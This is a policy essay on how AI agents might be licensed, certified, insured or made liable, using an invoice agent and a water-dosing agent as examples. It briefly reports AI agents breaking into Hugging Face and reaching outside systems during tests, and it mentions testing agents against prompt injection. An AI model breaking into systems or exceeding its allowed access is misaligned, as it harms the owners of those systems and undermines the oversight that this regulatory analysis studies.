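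The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports, and that changing it can help. It doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve alone, because the researchers combined it with central payment, repeated measurements and later a bonus. Most of an agent's work is also harder to check than pollution, which a second engineer can measure at the same chimney. Two certifiers may disagree about whether an agent wrote a good email.

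For invoice agents, a regulator could charge each developer a fixed fee, choose a certifier at random from an approved list and have another certifier retest one agent in five on new bills. If a retest cost as much as the original test, this would add about 20% to the cost of testing. The regulator could then drop certifiers whose results were repeatedly too generous.

The source of the money also matters when the tester needs the developer's technology. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. That doesn't show that METR softened its findings, and its reviews have criticised evidence from another developer, Anthropic. But an investigator who depends on free credits can't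 be sure of getting them next time. A central pool could buy the credits instead.

### Choosing a lenient certifier

Assigning certifiers centrally conflicts with the idea of a regulatory market, in which companies choose their certifier and competition improves the service. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, supports "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. But a developer choosing a certifier may want a quick pass more than an accurate test.

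*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose customers after failing their cars. The state set the standard and licensed the garages, but drivers could still reward leniency by choosing where to go. The study wasn't an experiment, so other differences between areas may explain part of the pattern, but the pattern fits the results from Gujarat.

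Competition could still improve testing if certifiers competed for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's business. The regulator could give more assignments to certifiers that found faults others had missed, or that did the same work for less. The regulator would need enough good certifiers to choose from. If only two firms could test an agent, its developer would soon know both, and random assignment would offer little protection.

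A regulator could let developers choose their certifier but make it harder to shop around for a lenient one. It could require every certifier to report failed and abandoned tests to a shared register, so that a developer couldn't take a failed agent elsewhere without the next certifier knowing. It could also publish how often the agents each certifier had passed made errors in use, adjusted for the kinds of bills they handled. A certifier with several bad results would then be questioned before its next customer was.

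### Recognition across borders

Suppose the invoice agent's company opens a subsidiary in Germany. A German bank could look up who runs the agent in a foreign register, as it could with the code Estonia plans to offer individuals. To accept the agent's permit, the bank would also have to trust a foreign certifier's test and find out quickly if the foreign regulator suspended the agent.

In the European Union, private certifiers approve many medical devices, and every member country automatically recognises their approval. Manufacturers therefore don't have to repeat tests in each country, but one weak certifier can expose patients across the union to unsafe devices. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone in many countries, under a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The union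 later tightened its supervision of certifiers and required them to make unannounced inspections.

Countries can also agree to recognise each other's certificates. Singapore and Finland have done this since 2021 with cybersecurity labels for household devices. They were able to start from a shared view of what a secure device needs, such as having no universal default password. Agreement would be harder for agents, because two countries might both require "human oversight" but disagree about whether a clerk who checks 10% of payments the next day provides it.

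For the German subsidiary, the local regulator could accept the foreign test report and still make its own decision about the permit. It would need to test the agent on German bills, which may have different layouts, tax details and common frauds, but it would not need to repeat the tests for prompt injection or obeying the payment limit. It should also keep the power to suspend the agent in Germany without the home regulator's agreement, because the home regulator might be slow to act against a domestic company whose mistakes were happening abroad.

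## Would licensing do more good than the alternatives?

Even a competent and honest certifier could waste money if its tests cost more than the mistakes they prevented, or if the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented the same mistakes for less. Economists have debated this trade-off in the licensing of human occupations for decades, and some of their evidence is relevant to AI agents.

### Hidden quality

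A company choosing an invoice agent can't see how often each one pays forged bills. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose half the agents on sale are careful and worth $10,000 a year to a buyer, and the other half are careless and worth $2,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $6,000. If a careful agent costs $7,000 a year to provide, its developer loses money and leaves the market, and only careless agents remain. A minimum standard that kept careless agents off the market would let the careful developer charge enough to stay in business.

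*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that even an agent's builders can't be sure what goal it has learned to pursue. It suggests that markets may need a "digital analog of occupational licensing", which would require special training methods for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. The paper leaves open who would run the licensing and how its rules would keep up with the technology. For bills, testing results seems better than regulating training, because nobody knows which training method reliably produces an agent that spots forgeries.

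If the only problem is that buyers can't judge an agent's quality, that justifies certification but not licensing. Buyers who trusted the certificate could pay more for a careful agent, and a company could still choose a cheap one and have a clerk check its work. Milton Friedman made this argument about human occupations in 1962. Licensing needs a further reason, such as harm to people who had no say in choosing the agent. For example, if the invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to a criminal, the company's choice of agent harms the supplier.

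### What licences have done for human work

Some of the best evidence that licensing can protect people comes from American midwives. Twenty-two states began requiring midwives to be licensed between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown et al., 2020) uses the different dates of these laws to compare deaths from pregnancy and childbirth with and without licensing. The requirement was associated with 7–8% fewer maternal deaths, or roughly 50 fewer per 100,000 births at the death rate of the time (about 700 per 100,000).

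Maternal deaths might have fallen because hygiene was improving for other reasons when states passed these laws. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, so Anderson and colleagues checked whether the laws predicted those deaths too. The results suggested that general improvements in hygiene did not explain the fall in maternal deaths.

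Before these laws, anyone could work as a midwife, and one doctor or midwife usually had sole charge of a birth. Invoice agents are in a similar position today, since no law requires anyone to test them. The study is therefore encouraging about a first minimum standard, but it is much weaker evidence about tightening an existing one. It also averages over very different laws. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required a midwifery school and an examination.

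Licensing can also open a market. Kiser (2024) studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Utah's prescription trial similarly let an agent do work that the law had reserved for people.

The main drawback of licensing is higher prices. Licensing laws affect nearly 30% of American workers, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*. Using a national survey, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger reported in 2013 that licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable unlicensed ones, though some of that gap may reflect skills that the survey didn't measure. Government certification made much less difference to pay.

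The 18% doesn't apply to agents, because they earn no wages and their developers can copy them for every customer who wants one. A more relevant study, published by Kleiner and three colleagues in 2016, compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs independently with states that didn't. The stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, with no sign of a difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Requiring a clerk to approve every payment after the agent no longer needed that check would be similarly wasteful.

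### Reviews and examination scores

Customers may not care much about licences even when they can see them. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. The site displayed professionals' licences at different times, so the researchers could separate the licence's effect from other reasons for hiring someone. Reviews and prices strongly influenced customers, but a verified licence made little difference.

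Farronato and colleagues found that stricter state licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the site. This is good evidence against strict licences for work that customers can judge, but weaker evidence about safety, because a customer may give an electrician five stars months before a dangerous wiring fault appears.

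Reviews of invoice agents would also tend to miss rare errors. If an agent made one error in every 10,000 bills, a company that received 100 bills a week would see one wrong payment about every two years. Its review would mostly describe the agent's speed and price. A test result would add information that reviews lack, and could help a new developer with no reviews yet. Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

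Doctors' examination scores help predict their patients' risk of death, which patients can't easily judge themselves. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues examined about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure, involving patients treated by doctors who had trained abroad. A score about 20 points higher on part of the US licensing examination was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. In 2024 Bradley Gray and colleagues found that patients of newly trained hospital doctors who scored in the top quarter on a certification examination were 8% less likely to die within a week than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Several members of Gray's team worked for the board that runs the examination.

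Neither study shows how many lives the pass mark saves, since neither compared how patients fared with and without a rule barring doctors who failed. The link between scores and deaths also probably depends on doctors having learned medicine in similar ways. It may not hold for AI models, whose exam scores poorly predicted how well members of the public did when using them.

Gray and colleagues found no clear link between the ratings doctors had received from supervisors during training and deaths among their patients. This is a reason to be wary of promoting agents based on their supervisors' opinions. A count of wrong payments is a safer basis for promotion than a manager's impression that the agent is doing well.

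### Entry barriers and capture

Testing costs about the same however many customers an agent has. Suppose each test of an invoice agent costs $200,000 and the developer releases four versions a year. A developer with 10,000 customers would pay $80 per customer each year, while one with 20 customers would pay $40,000. The small developer would probably close, even if its agent was better.

The people who set a licensing test may want it to keep newcomers out. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Licensing Racket* (2025) that American licensing boards are too hard on newcomers and too soft on bad colleagues, largely because members of each profession run them. She had earlier found that the law required 85% of about 1,800 state boards to have a majority of members from the profession. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising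 dentists, sent dozens of letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

The history of midwife licensing complicates this objection. Doctors campaigned to abolish or license midwives, although studies at the time found that more mothers died under doctors' care than under trained midwives'. The campaign was at least partly self-serving, but the licences seem to have saved lives. A regulator should therefore judge a proposed test on the evidence, even if the largest developers are asking for it.

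In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing the development of AI models. They thought falling training costs would make licensing impossible to enforce, and that licensing would leave the market to a few companies whose shared flaws would then affect everyone. Much of that concentration has since happened without licensing, as most agents run on three model families. Licensing agents in use would be easier to enforce, because a bank can refuse an agent's payments without knowing who trained its model, but the worry about competition still applies.

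A government could lower the barrier by charging developers according to their number of customers, or by offering a cheap permit that requires little testing and covers payments under $500. It could also keep developers off the body that sets the pass mark. The alternatives to licensing also burden small firms. Firms told Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators coordinate their work, that privacy rules take a long time to navigate and that small organisations in particular need clearer guidance.

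### False reassurance and slow rules

Allensworth describes doctors who kept their licences, or got them back, after serious misconduct. Their patients took the licence as a sign that someone was watching. The company might make the same mistake with a certified invoice agent and stop checking its payments. The certificate could discourage this by stating the error rate that the test ruled out and the kinds of bill that the test didn't cover.

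The company should also remain liable for a licensed agent's mistakes. If a licence were a complete defence, the company would have less reason to check payments than if licences didn't exist. California's law on AI auditors avoids this, because an audit doesn't decide a case.

Technology may also outpace the rules. According to the law firm Wiggin, one of the DRCF's conclusions from talks with industry was that "speed is outpacing assurance". The DRCF suggested releasing agents' abilities in steps, so that people could monitor each one in real time. A permit that limits an agent's effects goes out of date more slowly than one that describes its technology, because a $5,000 limit on transfers can apply to any model. The tests will go out of date faster than those limits because fraudsters change their methods, so the regulator needs the power to update the tests without a new law.

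Courts and legislatures can be slow too. Britain's law on defective products dates from 1987, and the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, is only now consulting on whether to extend it to AI systems.

### When damages are enough

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between making people pay for harm and regulating them beforehand. They give quite different answers for the invoice agent and for a hypothetical agent that controls the chemicals added to a town's water supply:

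| Consideration | Invoice agent | Water agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | The company, which knows its suppliers and its bills | Probably a regulator that sees incidents at many waterworks |
| Whether the company could pay for the harm | Yes, because the permit caps payments at $20,000 a day | Perhaps not, if thousands of people fell ill |
| Whether anyone would make a claim | Probably, because an unpaid supplier complains | Not always, because an illness may take years to appear |
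| What it would cost to check everyone beforehand | A lot, with thousands of companies to check | Much less, with few waterworks |

A company already bears most of the loss when its invoice agent makes a mistake. If the agent pays a fraudster $4,900, the company normally still owes the real supplier, so it has good reason to choose a reliable agent and set a sensible payment limit.

Liability works much less well when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 million runs an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the company can lose at most $1 million, so its expected loss is only $1,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50,000 a year would prevent ten times that much expected damage, but paying for it would leave the company $49,000 a year worse off on average. Large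 losses from software are realistic. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion.

Deployers may also deny liability for acts they didn't foresee. Hadfield and Koh give the example of an agent told only to make $1 million. In August 2026 an American appeals court ruled that under federal hacking law a person, not the agent, accesses a computer. Techdirt noted that it is difficult to work out which person that is.

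Lawmakers are trying to close some of these gaps. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating AI systems as products, so that injured consumers could claim without proving fault. A court could also presume a defect when evidence was exceptionally hard to get. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

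The British proposals would help someone poisoned by the water agent more than a business that lost money through the invoice agent, because the existing law covers personal injury and some damage to consumers' property. However, they would help that person only after the poisoning.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the company in the $500 million example to insure against the whole amount. An insurer would need to charge at least $500,000 a year to break even on average. If the insurer dropped most of that premium for customers with the $50,000 safeguard, the company would save money by buying one. Insurance can thus restore the incentive that limited assets remove, provided the insurer can estimate the risk and check the safeguard.

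Both conditions are hard to meet for new kinds of agent. An insurer has few past losses to learn from, so it would need tests much like a certifier's, as the insurers behind AIUC-1 do. Insuring many copies of the same agent is also riskier, because they can all fail together. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "flash crash", when the stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. An insurer with 1,000 customers using the same agent would need to be able to pay them all in the same week, so it might cap its cover well below the possible loss.

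Compulsory insurance would add little for the invoice agent, because the company can usually absorb the losses it causes. For the water agent, it would at least ensure that victims received some money. But if no insurer would cover the agent, the requirement would amount to a ban imposed by private companies, and the waterworks would have nobody to appeal to.

### Duties on organisations

North Carolina didn't license midwives until 1935, but years earlier it had ordered them to wash their hands before touching a patient. Such a rule requires no examinations or applications, and it applies to everyone at once. A government could similarly require everyone who deploys an invoice agent to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details, keep records of each payment, and name a manager responsible for the agent.

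The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's competition and consumer regulator, sets out one possible alternative to licensing for businesses that deal with the public. A business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. It should test the agent, have a person check its decisions regularly and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

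Those duties fall on the deployer, which may be unable to inspect the model. A committee of British MPs and peers therefore wants developers to have due diligence duties too, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). For the invoice agent, the developer might have to tell the company about every change to the model.

Some organisations already need regulatory permission. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority warned technology firms about agents that arrange borrowing, payments or investments for consumers. A company would probably not need authorisation to use an agent to pay its own bills, but a developer that moved money for its customers might. Authorising the organisation avoids a new approval for every software update, but it also means the regulator may never review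 a version that goes on to make a mistake.

General duties let the company decide whether its testing was good enough. That is reasonable for an agent that handles bills, since a poor decision mostly costs the company its own money. With the water agent, the public would have to trust the judgement of whoever wanted to switch it on.

### Enforcing existing law

On 30 October 2026 the DRCF's members, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). This joint statement describes each regulator's current work on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers, and how existing laws apply to these agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, summarises the statement as a reminder that the law still applies to AI agents, including those that companies offer to consumers.

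The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November, setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A licence would change this, because a firm that needs approval has to approach the regulator first.

Enforcement had already begun, though gently. On 8 October the data protection regulator announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after agents reached outside systems during tests. It said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026) points out in *AI agents* that nobody had been found in breach. The regulator also conceded that current ways of training models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law.

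Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, on a DRCF paper of March 2026, explains that an agent working across platforms may also trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law, and that this exposes gaps between regulators. Loosemore says the regulators are mainly concerned with consumers, and that as far as he knows no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

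Existing law is still the cheapest option, since the regulators and courts already exist. The joint statement is about consumers' agents, but the same approach suits the invoice agent well. Fraud, debt and data protection law already cover most of what could go wrong, and other companies would learn what to avoid from a few well-publicised cases. Existing law could also protect the town in advance if the water regulator already has the power to approve changes to a treatment plant, because it could then add the agent to its checks without a new licensing body.

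### Where permission beforehand helps

Suppose the company's 100 bills a week average $1,000 each. An agent that gets 1 in 1,000 wrong would cost it about $5,200 a year in errors, and one that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong would cost it about $520. Testing that reliably separated the two would be worth nearly $4,700 a year. The company would keep that saving, so it already has a reason to pay extra for a certified agent. A compulsory licence would mostly force it to do what it would want to do anyway, and would be a nuisance if it preferred to keep the clerk and buy the cheaper agent.

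The case for a licence is stronger if an agent's mistakes harm other people or happen all at once. An agent that pays bills from its clients' accounts could lose money that its deployer can't repay. If 10,000 companies used the same version, one successful forged bill could cost them $5,000 each, or $50 million in a day. No single company has much reason to prevent the combined loss, because each would lose only $5,000. That is a reason to require new versions to be released gradually, which banks could enforce through the permits.

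An agent that controls chemical dosing in a water supply needs the regulator's permission before it runs, even if its owner is rich and fully insured, because money can't undo a death. As with driverless cars, testing alone couldn't show that fatal errors were rare enough. The regulator would do more good by requiring a pump that physically can't release a dangerous dose, whatever instruction the agent sends. It could ban use of the agent until an engineer had inspected the pump.
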